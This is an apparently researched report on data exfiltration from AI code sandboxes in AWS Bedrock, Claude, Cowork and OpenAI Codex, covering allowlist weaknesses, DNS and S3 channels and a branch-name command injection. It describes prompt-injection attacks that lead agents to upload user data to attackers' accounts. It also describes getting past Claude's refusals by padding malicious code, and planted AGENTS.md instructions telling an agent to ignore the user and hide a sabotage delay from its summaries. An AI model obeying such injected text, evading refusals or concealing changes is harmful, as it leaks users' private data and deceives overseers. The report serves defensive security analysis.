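This channel is much faster than DNS. AWS's preview documentation allowed uploads to S3 of up to 5 GB. At 125 bytes per lookup, a file of that size would need 40 million DNS lookups:

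5,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 125 bytes = 40,000,000 lookups

The channel also works without an execution role. A bucket's owner can make it public or create a URL that grants temporary permission to read or write a particular file, and code in the sandbox can use either without any permissions of its own. Gebala had expected theft through S3 to require a role with permission to write to the attacker's bucket, and recommended limiting the role as the defence. Sood's result means a limited role protects the rest of the customer's account, but not the files a user uploaded to the session.

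Sonrai Security says this is not a vulnerability in Bedrock, because AWS had documented S3 access since the interpreter's release. AWS also can't know which buckets each customer needs, and a new restriction might break legitimate work. These are good reasons not to change every existing interpreter at once, but AWS could still offer a setting in which customers list their own buckets, as they already can in VPC mode.

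### The three network modes in late 2026

By late 2026 AWS no longer promised complete isolation in sandbox mode. *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes an environment with "limited external network access". *Resource management* adds that code can use S3, but does not mention that the buckets can belong to anyone. It also no longer contains a phrase about DNS that Unit 42 quoted in April. The table combines the documentation with tests that Gebala and Sonrai Security ran after the DNS fix.

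| Mode | Where code can connect | Lookups of outside names | What the customer has to configure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Any public internet address | Allowed | The role |
| Sandbox | Amazon S3, including other people's buckets | Blocked since 15 April 2026 | The role |
| VPC | Wherever the customer's network rules allow | Allowed unless the customer filters them | The role, network rules, access to S3 and DNS filtering |

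Public mode is suitable for code that needs the internet and handles nothing confidential. Developers may get it without choosing it, because AWS made it the default in an experimental library for deploying interpreters. The library also created a role whenever the developer did not supply one.

VPC mode can be the most restrictive, but only after extra configuration. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, an interpreter in this mode has no internet access by default and can communicate only with resources in the same private network. Gebala built a network with no internet connection and found that google.com still resolved, because the customer's network rules don't apply to AWS's standard DNS resolver. Gebala did not set up a name server to receive data, but BeyondTrust had used the same DNS path in sandbox mode.

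AWS sells a DNS filter called Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall. When Gebala repeated the test with a filter that allowed only Amazon's domain names, the outside lookups failed. Unit 42 also recommends the firewall. AWS was therefore right that VPC mode gives customers control over DNS, but customers have to add the filter themselves.

The usual advice in March 2026 was to leave sandbox mode. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told Infosecurity Magazine that administrators should immediately move critical work to VPC mode. After 15 April, a company that had done this without adding the DNS filter would have been less protected against DNS tunnelling than one that had stayed in sandbox mode.

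S3 needs a separate rule. In VPC mode, a customer can send S3 traffic through a gateway endpoint, a private connection to S3, and attach a policy that lists the permitted buckets. Requests to an attacker's bucket then fail, even if the bucket is public. Sonrai Security recommends this for any interpreter that needs S3.

Code in the microVM can get an attached role's credentials in every mode. If someone steals them, CloudTrail attributes the thief's actions to the interpreter, so reading files from S3 can look like the interpreter's normal work. BeyondTrust found that even with the extra logging turned on, CloudTrail recorded who had called the interpreter and when, but not the code they had submitted. To see that code, customers must set up a separate log for each interpreter they create.

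## Data theft through an approved address in Claude's code execution

Amazon's sandbox mode let code write to a stranger's S3 bucket because its network rule permitted all of S3. The code interpreter in Anthropic's assistant Claude had the same weakness in October 2025. Its network rule permitted Anthropic's own API, which other people's programs use to access Claude. An attacker could steal a user's data by getting Claude to upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account.

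### The container and its network settings

Claude's first data analysis tool ran JavaScript in the user's own browser. On 9 September 2025 Anthropic introduced a container on its servers, where Claude could run shell commands, Python and JavaScript. Anthropic advertised it as a way to make spreadsheets, slides and PDFs. In *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, Willison (2025) examined it that day and found a Linux system with 9 GB of memory, in which Claude worked as root. The kernel version began with 4.4.0, as it usually does under gVisor, and Anthropic has since confirmed that this container uses gVisor.

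Traffic from the container passed through a proxy, a server that forwarded requests only to addresses on an allowlist. When Willison asked Claude to fetch ordinary web pages, the proxy blocked the requests, but Claude could install a Python package. The allowlist contained GitHub, the main package sites for Python and JavaScript, and two Anthropic addresses, including api.anthropic.com.

Owners of company accounts can set network access to none, package managers only, package managers plus domains they name, or nearly the whole internet. The default depends on the subscription. The table draws on Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data*, which is an extract from a report in The Register, and on the late 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*.

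| Plan | Network default, October 2025 | Network default, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Feature not available | On, for approved package sources |
| Pro and Max | On | On, for approved package sources |
| Team | Off; once enabled, on for every member | Unclear: the help page gives both "disabled" and "package managers only" |
| Enterprise | Off | Off |

In October 2025 users still had to turn on the feature itself, according to PPC Land's *Claude launches file creation for professional documents*. The switch Willison saw came with a warning about the security risks of network access. By late 2026 Anthropic had turned code execution on by default on individual plans, including the free one, so many people now have a networked sandbox without having chosen one.

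### From a document to the attacker's account

Johann Rehberger, who had reported the shared containers in ChatGPT, noticed that the first address on Anthropic's approved list was api.anthropic.com. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the attack he built using that address in October 2025.

The victim gives Claude a document from the attacker and asks for a summary. The document contains instructions for Claude to look up the victim's most recent conversation and save the text as a file in the sandbox. Claude could look up the conversation because Anthropic had just let it search past chats. Claude then runs a short program that sends the file to Anthropic's Files API, a storage service for developers.

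A program identifies itself to this service with an API key, a secret string that belongs to one account. The malicious document includes the attacker's key, so the file goes into the attacker's storage. In Rehberger's recorded demonstration, the file appeared there after the upload, and he opened it in a chat with Claude.

Once the attack began, Claude used the user's permissions to fetch the stolen conversation and put it in the sandbox, much as ChatGPT later fetched emails in Check Point's Gmail demonstration. An attacker could therefore take anything Claude could read for that user, including project files and data from connected services.

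The channel could also carry large amounts of data. Rehberger gives a limit of 30 MB per file, with no limit on the number of files. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), a report for Oasis Security, gives limits of 500 MB per file and 100 GB per organisation. Even at the lower limit, the Files API accepts 30 MB in one request, far more than DNS tunnelling can carry in a reasonable time.

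### Why the allowlist could not stop the upload

If a developer asks Claude to write a program that uploads a report to the developer's own Anthropic account, and Claude tests it in the sandbox, the request goes to api.anthropic.com with the developer's key. Rehberger's malicious request went to the same address, used the same function and differed only in the key. A proxy that checks only the destination must therefore allow both requests or block both.

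Approving an address protects data only if everyone who can receive data there is trustworthy. Anthropic runs api.anthropic.com, but anyone can open an account there, and Luz found that a free account was enough for the attack.

The thief also has to be able to read the data afterwards. Luz first considered having Claude send the stolen text to the attacker's account as an ordinary prompt, but Anthropic does not show account holders the prompts sent with their keys. The Files API worked because it keeps uploads in the account, where the owner can't download them directly but can ask Claude to read them out. The allowlist entry for the address allowed both prompts and file uploads, and it would also allow any function Anthropic added there later.

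The same attack might work through GitHub, where anyone can create a repository. In principle, code in the sandbox could use an attacker's credentials to copy files into the attacker's repository. Willison had guessed in September that allowing access to GitHub opened many ways to leak data, and Rehberger suspected that other approved sites would allow similar attacks, but neither demonstrated one. OpenAI's preset allowlist for Codex raises the same concern.

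### Refusals and retries

Rehberger's attack worked on the first try, but he had not recorded it, and Claude refused his later attempts for a long time. A plain-text API key was especially likely to trigger a refusal, and simple encodings did not reliably disguise it. Rehberger eventually got past the refusals by surrounding the malicious part with a lot of harmless code. He published no success rate and withheld the exact text.

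The refusals slowed Rehberger down, but they wouldn't have protected a victim for long, because an attacker can test the document on their own account without alerting anyone and send it out only once it works.

By March 2026 Luz had a prompt that presented the upload as a programming exercise. Luz reports that it "consistently" succeeded, but again gives no success rate. The prompt was part of the user's own message, which probably helped. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which an employee was tricked into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code on their own machine. Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model defences check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user appeared to have asked for the credentials to be sent.

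Newer models resist injected instructions better. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. If the lower rate held for a document that 10,000 people uploaded, about ten of them would still lose data:

10,000 uploads × 0.001 = 10 successful attacks

An attacker who had practised would presumably do better.

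In that account, published in May 2026, Anthropic concludes that the model could not have helped prevent theft through an approved address because there was "nothing anomalous for it to catch". Rehberger's experience suggests otherwise, since Claude repeatedly detected a problem with the key. But Anthropic is right that the network controls have to work even when the model is fooled.

### Anthropic's warning and its handling of the report

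Anthropic had warned about this type of attack on its help page when it launched the feature. It said that hidden instructions in a file or website could make Claude read sensitive data from a connected source and leak it through a network request from the sandbox. It advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Willison thought this was "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users", although he wasn't sure what more Anthropic could do.

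The warning was accurate, but the advice was hard for users to follow. Uploading a file takes one command, and someone who wanted a document summarised would have had to recognise a request to Anthropic's own API as theft before it finished. Users also had little reason to expect that a setting named "package managers only" would let code upload files to a stranger's account.

Rehberger reported the attack on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered the matter a model safety issue. Rehberger argued in his post that the default network setting was a security vulnerability because it let an adversary take private data.

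On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and said it had wrongly closed the report because of a process error. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that the confirmation came after Rehberger had published, and that the magazine had asked Anthropic whether it planned a fix.

The first classification had some basis, because the attack fails if Claude ignores the hidden instructions. But the missing check on the API key was a gap in the network controls. Anthropic's change of position settled how it would classify such reports but did not close the channel.

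### The same upload from Claude Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read and change files in a folder the user selects. Its code ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer rather than in a hosted sandbox, but the virtual machine allowed connections to api.anthropic.com.

Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Rehberger's method also worked in Cowork. The test user connected a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file disguised as a Skill, an add-on for Claude. The file contained hidden instructions for Claude to upload the largest document it could find. Claude sent a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account, and Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload.

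PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after the user gave it a malicious guide to connecting a software tool. Using a stronger model therefore didn't guarantee protection, though two successful attacks don't show how often either model would have complied.

The virtual machine kept Claude away from the rest of the computer, as Anthropic intended, but the attack needed only the folder the user had shared and the approved address. Moving the sandbox to the user's computer increased the potential loss, because a shared folder can hold years of work that nobody would have uploaded to a chat.

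Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops and had left a known flaw open. By 16 January, Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was deploying updates to Cowork's virtual machine, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

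### The route through ordinary chats in 2026

The upload still worked in ordinary Claude chats when Oasis Security published its research on 18 March 2026, more than four months after Anthropic had accepted Rehberger's report. Luz could use a link instead of a malicious document. The link could open Claude with a question already typed in, and part of that text could be invisible to the user. When the user pressed Enter, Claude received the hidden text too. In the demonstration, Claude searched the user's history for a message about health and uploaded it.

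Luz also found that links beginning with claude.com could forward visitors to any other site. With such a link, an attacker could have bought a search advertisement that displayed Anthropic's real address but led to the prepared chat.

Anthropic fixed the invisible-text issue before publication. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reported that Anthropic was still working on the remaining issues, and Oasis Security left that wording unchanged when it updated the article on 27 May.

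In July, Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* described a link that opened Claude's desktop app and sent a prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter. The attack again used the Files API to take past conversations. The report describes it as working on a default installation but does not give a test date. Anthropic fixed the automatic sending and had by then also fixed the forwarding links. These fixes made it harder to get instructions to Claude, but did not stop Claude from uploading a file if instructions arrived some other way.

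### Three ways to close the channel

Anthropic could remove its API from the allowlist, check whose key a request carries, or turn off the sandbox's network access. By late 2026 it had added the key check to one product and turned off network access by default for some customers.

| Remedy | What it would stop | What users would lose | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove api.anthropic.com | Uploads to any Anthropic account | Running code that calls Claude | Not adopted for chat; the address is still listed |
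| Accept only the session's own credentials | Uploads to another Anthropic account | Using a different Anthropic account from the sandbox | Adopted for Cowork's virtual machine; not announced for chat |
| Turn off network access | Direct uploads from the sandbox to any site | Installing packages and downloading data | Default for Enterprise; optional on other plans |

Rehberger had recommended the key check in October 2025. According to Anthropic's May 2026 account, Cowork performs it with a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts requests to the API and passes only those that carry the machine's own session token, a temporary credential issued for that session, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the code.

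Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell a request from Cowork apart from one sent by any other customer's program. The attacker's key is valid, so only a check inside the virtual machine can detect that a request with that key comes from someone else's session. Anthropic's Git proxy for Claude Code on the web also checks more than the destination.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a domain approves everything code can do there. This is a better way to think about allowlists, but it makes them much harder to write, because someone has to know every function of every approved service and keep checking as those services change.

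Removing the address of Anthropic's API from the approved list would be simpler. Anthropic says Cowork cannot function without the API. That was clearly true of the first version, where the program that passed messages between Claude and its tools ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved that program out, so the reason may be weaker now. In ordinary chats, installing a Python package does not require the API. Removing the address would still leave GitHub on the list.

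According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), Cowork has run on Anthropic's servers by default since July 2026, so most new work now runs in a hosted sandbox. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a compulsory proxy outside the sandbox, which code inside cannot reconfigure, and says that the sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours. Short-lived tokens would not stop Rehberger's attack, because the attacker supplies the key. The overview does not mention whether the new proxy rejects other accounts' keys, as the one in the virtual machine does.

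Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start by turning off network access, which requires no judgement about individual sites. It says on its help page that doing so "eliminates this risk entirely". This claim is reasonable for the sandbox if the block also covers DNS, which OpenAI and Amazon had both overlooked. However, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that the setting does not apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or connected outside services, which owners have to control separately.

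The page-fetching tool has also leaked data. Much like ChatGPT's download tool, it was designed by Anthropic to open only exact addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned. In July 2026 Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in that design and tricked Claude into leaking personal information. A company that had turned off the sandbox's network to prevent Rehberger's attack would still have needed to disable or restrict this tool.

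## Setup access, secrets and a stolen GitHub token in OpenAI's Codex cloud

Anthropic advised cautious organisations to turn off network access in Claude's sandbox. A coding agent can rarely start without it, because most projects need packages from the internet before they will run. OpenAI's Codex cloud therefore allows network access while it prepares a project. Before the model begins work, it removes the developer's secrets and, by default, turns off the network. These measures protect well against a model that follows a stranger's instructions, but they did not help against a flaw that BeyondTrust reported in December 2025, which let an attacker run commands and steal a GitHub token before the model had started.

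### How a task begins

According to an early description by OpenAI, saved on Readwise, Codex starts a new Docker container from a standard image, copies the repository into it, runs the setup script and then disables the network. OpenAI said that, as of May 2026, setup scripts still had full internet access and the settings that restrict it applied only to the agent.

Setup scripts need a password or token to download private packages. Codex can store this credential as a secret or an environment variable. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex Cloud Environments* that a secret gets an extra layer of encryption and is available only to setup scripts. An environment variable lasts for the whole task, and the agent can read it. A developer who enters a database password as an environment variable therefore exposes it to every command the agent runs.

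Codex also used to keep each secret in an environment variable for the whole task, an OpenAI employee explained in the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*. OpenAI replaced the variable with a file that Codex creates for the setup script and deletes immediately afterwards.

Codex can save the prepared container and reuse it for later tasks for up to 12 hours, according to The Forge, an independent tutorial. When a task starts from a saved container, Codex can run a shorter maintenance script, for example to update packages. Codex discards the saved container if a script, secret or environment variable changes.

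Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug that a stranger reported, and the report contains hidden instructions to send the company's package token to an outside server. Even if Codex follows them, it can't send the token, because the token is no longer in the container and the network is off. Claude's repeated refusals offered no such assurance, and Rehberger eventually got around them.

The source code and the environment variables are still there, and they could leak through the agent's own work. If the developer publishes a pull request to a public repository, anything the agent wrote into it becomes public, including the values of any environment variables. Somebody has to read the changes first, but a value hidden in a long test file would be easy to miss.

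### What a malicious package can do during setup

Many packages run code when they are installed. During setup, that code runs in a container that holds the source code and secrets and has internet access. A malicious package could read the package token and send it out without any prompt injection. OpenAI's two phases would not prevent this theft, because it would happen before the second phase began.

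Developers face the same danger when they install packages on their own computers, where there is usually more to steal. But in a cloud task, it can be less obvious which packages are being installed. Vaughan's example maintenance script reinstalls packages in case the project's package list has changed. That list is part of the repository, so a task on an outside contributor's branch could install whatever the contributor had added to the list.

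A package can also leave things behind for the agent phase, such as a copy of a secret in an ordinary file. Deleting OpenAI's temporary file would not remove that copy. Developers can also leave a copy by mistake. The person who started the forum thread needed private code from GitHub, and the setup script saved a GitHub token in Git's configuration, a plain text file, so that Git would use it for every download. The agent can read the token there unless the script deletes the entry or OpenAI cleans up the file. The OpenAI employee told the developer to run the Git configuration during setup because Codex wipes the variable afterwards, but nobody in the thread mentioned the copy in Git's configuration.

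Instructions can survive as well. Codex automatically loads AGENTS.md, a file in which a project's developers describe how they want the agent to work. NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, planted its own instructions in such a file. According to a summary on daily.dev, the team instructed the agent to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to programs written in Go, and keep the change out of its summaries. Comments in the code were meant to mislead a second agent that summarised the pull request.

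OpenAI concluded that this was not significantly riskier than an ordinary compromised package. That is largely right, since a package that can write to the project can also damage it without the agent's help. But the agent makes the damage harder to trace, because the delay becomes part of the project's own code under a description that doesn't mention it. Removing the package later would not remove the delay.

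Anything left in the container could also affect later tasks that start from the saved copy. A developer who discovers a bad package should remove it from the project, reset the saved container, and replace any secret that was available during setup.

### Why some developers want secrets for longer

OpenAI's rule interferes with ordinary work. The developer in *Codex best practices for persistent secrets* was writing a Python program that calls several language models. The program needs API keys whenever it runs, so Codex could not properly test it without them. The developer could put the keys in environment variables, but reasonably asked what secrets were for then.

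*Codex scheme for operations requiring secret access after "setup" runs* called the restriction "an almost immediate blocker to serious use" for projects with private packages. If the agent needs another private package halfway through a task, it cannot fetch it. The Go developer's repositories also accepted only signed changes, which carry cryptographic proof of who made them. Without a signing key in Codex, the developer had to download every pull request, sign it and upload it again.

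In the API-key thread, a user named Knavillus defended OpenAI's choice. Knavillus saw no way to give a key to a program in the container without also giving it to the agent, which can read everything there. Knavillus had Codex run the tests that need no outside service, and ran the others locally after the pull request arrived. The original poster found this sensible but was disappointed that Codex could not run the code it wrote. The poster considered creating separate keys for Codex and discarding them afterwards.

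Disposable keys are a good compromise. If someone stole a key with a low spending limit, its owner might lose only a few dollars. But disposable keys don't suit every service. For example, a disposable database password still gives access to the whole database while it is valid.

The proposal in the private-package thread was an installation script that the agent could call but not change. The script would run separately with access to the secret, so the agent couldn't simply print the token. However, the agent can edit the package list before it calls the script. An attacker who controlled the agent could add a malicious package, whose code would run during installation, where the secret is available. To prevent this, the script would have to accept only packages from an approved list, or keep the token away from the code that packages run.

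In 2026 another developer asked in *Feature Request* for temporary secrets that Codex would supply to approved commands and mask in any output. Each secret would have an expiry time and a record of its use. Masking would catch accidental leaks, but a determined attacker could have a program encode a password before printing it, much as Sood disguised the metadata address in Amazon's interpreter. OpenAI replied by pointing to the existing secrets for setup and gave no timeline for anything more. OpenAI says its newer hosted environments for agents, a separate product, can already keep a secret's real value outside the sandbox.

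### A branch name that ran as a command

BeyondTrust's finding concerned the token that Codex needs to copy a private repository from GitHub, which developers don't enter themselves. The token was in the container during the copying. OpenAI had apparently kept it from code that ran later, and the Go developer had noticed that setup scripts could not use it. But BeyondTrust found a way to run commands while Codex was still copying the repository.

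Software projects keep parallel versions of their code in named branches. When a user started a task, Codex put the name of the chosen branch into a command and passed it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Codex did not check the name for characters that tell a shell one command has ended and another begins, so a branch name could carry a second command, which the shell would run. This type of flaw is called command injection. SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* explains that the injected command could capture the token in plain text as Codex used it.

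The network was open at this stage, so the command could send the token directly to BeyondTrust's server. It could also print the token in the task's visible output, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes. The theft did not involve the model, so neither the model's training nor the offline agent phase could have prevented it. Stronger isolation would not have helped either, because the token was already inside the container.

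According to BeyondTrust, quoted by The Hacker News, the researchers changed the branch name in the web request that creates a task. This method is of limited use to an attacker, because starting a task from their own account gets them a token for their own GitHub repositories. To get someone else's token, the attacker would first need that person's Codex login.

Such a login can be stored on the victim's computer, which explains why press accounts list so many affected products. Codex's command-line program, code-editor extension and software development kit (a library for building on Codex) do much of their work locally, where the flaw in the cloud container is irrelevant. But Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens* reports that Codex stored login data in a file on the user's computer. BeyondTrust showed that locally stored credentials could start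 the same attack through OpenAI's servers. A thief who had copied the file could thus have used the victim's Codex login to gain access to GitHub.

### Disguised branches in a shared repository

In the more dangerous version, an attacker without a stolen login could create a real branch with a malicious name and wait for a colleague to use Codex on it.

GitHub doesn't allow spaces in branch names, which makes it awkward to write a command in one. BeyondTrust got around this with a standard shell feature that stands in for a space. The name would still have looked odd in Codex's list of branches, so the researchers began it with "main" and 94 ideographic spaces, the wide blank characters used in Chinese and Japanese text. These pushed the rest of the name out of view, so the user saw a branch that appeared to be called "main".

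Vaughan (2026) notes in *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* that the attacker needed write access to the repository. The victim also had to start a Codex task on the malicious branch. A stranger who can only propose changes from a personal copy of a project doesn't have write access, but a contractor, an employee or someone who had taken over a colleague's account might. An attacker who could also make the malicious branch the repository's default would affect more people, because Codex would be more likely to use that branch.

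Anyone who can write to a repository can already read and change its code, so the attack was worthwhile because the victim's token might also give access to other repositories. Suppose a contractor can write to one project at a company, and an employee on that project has connected Codex to it and 39 others. A token stolen from the employee could give the contractor access to those 39. If the employee had connected only the shared project, the contractor would have gained little beyond the ability to act in the employee's name.

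Kinnaird McQuade of BeyondTrust wrote that the flaw gave read and write access to "a victim's entire codebase". This is true for users who had connected all their repositories to Codex. Some had, including the Go developer, who mentioned that the Codex app could access every repository in their organisation. Users who had connected fewer repositories would have lost less.

The token expired quickly, so an attacker had to use it soon after stealing it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that BeyondTrust used automation to get around the time limit. A program can receive a token and start copying repositories within seconds, so quick expiry gives limited protection against a prepared attacker.

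One malicious branch could affect everyone who used Codex on it, because Codex would have processed the branch name the same way for each user. Accounts differ on how far BeyondTrust tested this. SecurityWeek writes that the researchers succeeded in automating an attack on several users of one repository, while SC Media and SiliconANGLE describe it as something an attacker could have done. None of the three reports a real theft.

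### A second token in code reviews

Codex also reviews code on GitHub. When a developer writes "@codex" in a comment on a pull request, Codex starts a container to examine the changes. BeyondTrust did this on a branch with a malicious command hidden in its name. The review container ran the command and sent a different token to the researchers' server.

This second credential was an installation access token, which GitHub issues to an app installed by an account or organisation. It carries the app's permissions, whereas the first token let Codex act for a particular user. The OpenAI employee had told the Go developer to give the app read and write access to code and pull requests. A stolen installation token could therefore allow writing as well as reading, but only in the repositories the organisation had opened to the app.

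With the review route, the victim didn't have to choose a branch in Codex, only request a review of a pull request. OpenAI says Codex can also review pull requests automatically. On a repository with automatic reviews turned on, opening the pull request might have been enough, but BeyondTrust's quoted description covers only a review that the researchers requested themselves.

### Fixes between December and February

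BeyondTrust reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a platform for vulnerability reports. OpenAI issued a first fix within a week and strengthened it over the following month. A user called hasamba, who summarized BeyondTrust's report on social media, dated the second fix to January, as did SC Media.

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw | 0 |
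| 23 December 2025 | OpenAI issues a first fix | 7 |
| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI fixes how the shell handles branch names | 37 |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenAI adds further shell protection and reduces the token's access | 45 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI rates the flaw "Critical Priority 1" and permits publication | 51 |
| 30 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes | 104 |

The changes to the shell dealt with the cause. Escaping text marks it so that the shell treats every character as part of a name rather than as an instruction. OpenAI also improved its checks on the names.

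OpenAI also limited the token's scope and lifetime. If someone found another way to run commands during setup, a stolen token would open fewer repositories or permit fewer actions, and the thief would have less time to use it. The press accounts don't give the exact limits, so it is hard to say how much a thief could still do. Claude Code on the web goes further by keeping the real GitHub token out of the machine.

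The critical rating seems fair. The victim only had to use Codex normally on what looked like the main branch for the attacker to be able to reach private code elsewhere. The attacker needed write access, which ruled out most strangers, but companies and open-source projects do their work in shared repositories. BeyondTrust recommended that users reduce the permissions they give coding agents, look for unusual branch names in shared repositories and replace their GitHub tokens regularly. Reducing permissions is the most useful of these steps, because a disguised branch name is easy to overlook and an attacker can use a token long before its owner replaces it.

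### Rehberger's server on an approved domain

At first, Codex's agent phase was always offline. OpenAI added optional internet access on 3 June 2025 and left it off by default, as Willison noted that day. A developer who turns it on can allow every domain, list domains individually, or start from a preset list called "Common dependencies", which covers sites developers often need for downloading packages and other people's code.

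Johann Rehberger searched the preset's 71 domains for one where an attacker could run a server, and soon found azure.com. Anyone can rent a virtual machine through Microsoft's Azure and give it a public name that ends in cloudapp.azure.com. The preset's entry for azure.com also covered these names.

Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, published in August 2025, describes the attack. Rehberger rented a machine in Azure and prepared a program that would connect to it and accept commands. He then described the program in a GitHub issue (a bug report attached to a repository) as a tool for checking the connection. When he asked Codex to investigate the issue, the agent downloaded the program from GitHub, whose domains are also on the list, and ran it.

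Rehberger could then control the container from his own machine. He looked at its settings and environment variables. An attacker could also have taken the source code or used the container's computing power, but could not have read secrets that Codex had removed after setup unless the setup script had left a copy. Codex started the program several times, apparently because it kept trying to complete the connection check.

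Codex's final message to the user opened with "Heyo, I'm Copirate". Rehberger had accidentally left an instruction file for GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, in the repository, and Codex had followed that too. The mistake was harmless, but it shows how readily Codex took instructions from files in the project.

For the attack to work, the user had to turn on internet access and select the preset, and the model had to treat the bug report as genuine. Rehberger demonstrated this in his own repository and gave no success rate. The upload to Anthropic's API put the files in the attacker's account on a trusted company's service, but this connection went to a server the attacker fully controlled, so checking account keys would not have stopped it. OpenAI would have had to remove azure.com or replace it with the few exact addresses that packages need.

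Rehberger reported the problem on 10 June 2025, a week after the feature appeared, and OpenAI closed the report as not applicable the same day. In OpenAI's defense, the default setting was safe, and it had clearly warned about prompt injection and stolen code. But a developer who chooses a list called "Common dependencies" over unrestricted access has tried to follow that warning, and has no reason to expect that one entry allows connections to any server a stranger rents from Microsoft. OpenAI had asked for feedback on the list in its documentation, but it had not acted on Rehberger's by the time he published his findings in August.

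### The limit on request types

A second OpenAI control restricts the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS web requests, which programs normally use to fetch or ask about information. It blocks the types that programs use to upload or change things, such as POST and PUT.

This would stop the attack in OpenAI's own warning, where the script sends the commit message out in a POST request. But an attacker could rewrite it as a GET request and put the message in the address, as Willison tried with ChatGPT's download tool. An address can hold much more data than a DNS name can. If each address carries 2,000 characters of base64 data, a 100,000-byte file needs 67 requests, compared with 800 DNS lookups in the earlier example.

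2,000 characters × 3/4 = 1,500 bytes per request

100,000 bytes ÷ 1,500 bytes = 67 requests, rounded up

The limit therefore does little when the attacker owns the server, as in Rehberger's attack, because the server can record every address it receives and put new commands in its replies. Rehberger does not report whether he turned the limit on, so his demonstration doesn't show whether his program would have worked with it on.

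The limit is much more useful on sites where the attacker only has an account. An attacker with a GitHub account can read files uploaded to their own repository but can't see GitHub's log of the addresses visitors request, so blocking uploads removes the easiest way to send them data. The drawback for developers is that an agent under this limit can't clone another project, because Git uses POST requests to clone over HTTP.

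### The list in 2026

PromptArmor assessed Codex's settings in *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (3 May 2026), rating each of the agent's network options by how easily a prompt injection could use it to steal data.

| Agent internet access | Where code can connect | PromptArmor's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nowhere | Recommended |
| On, with an empty list | Only domains the developer adds | Medium risk |
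| On, with "Common dependencies" | OpenAI's 71 domains, and any the developer adds | High risk |
| On, unrestricted | Any domain | Critical risk |

PromptArmor says Rehberger's attack "remains viable today" but does not describe repeating it. Newer models may be less willing to run a strange program from a bug report. The network part of the claim is easier to check. In May 2026, 11 months after Rehberger's report, OpenAI's list still had 71 domains, including azure.com. It also included github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, where anyone can open an account and store files, and google.com, which has many services under it.

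PromptArmor adds that a preset's popularity itself attracts attackers. An attacker who wants to trick many Codex users doesn't know which sites each of them has approved, but can assume that many chose OpenAI's list. One attack built around azure.com would then work on all of those environments. If a company uses its own short list, the attacker has to find out what is on it.

It recommended keeping the agent offline or, where that is impractical, starting from an empty list and creating a separate environment for each kind of work. A Python project might then need only pypi.org and pythonhosted.org, the two domains from which Python's installer normally downloads packages. If uploads were also blocked, code in the container could still send requests to those sites, but an attacker would have great difficulty reading those requests.

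PromptArmor notes that Lockdown Mode, a setting OpenAI introduced on 29 April 2026 to reduce the risk of prompt injection in ChatGPT, did not apply to Codex. As of May, developers chose the network settings for the Codex cloud environments they created, so a company's protection depended on each developer's choice.

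## Google Jules and Devin as agents with open internet access

Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin had open internet access by default. In 2025 Rehberger showed that text in a bug report or on a web page could get either agent to send out private data or give him control of its machine. His attack on Codex worked only where a developer had turned on internet access, because Codex's agent phase is offline by default.

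Jules did much the same work as Codex cloud and ran each task in a new virtual machine. Google opened it to the public on 19 May 2025, according to the company's *Changelog* (2025). Devin also worked on a remote machine, with a command line and a web browser. Users could give it a task from Slack and leave it to work alone.

### One researcher with a paid account

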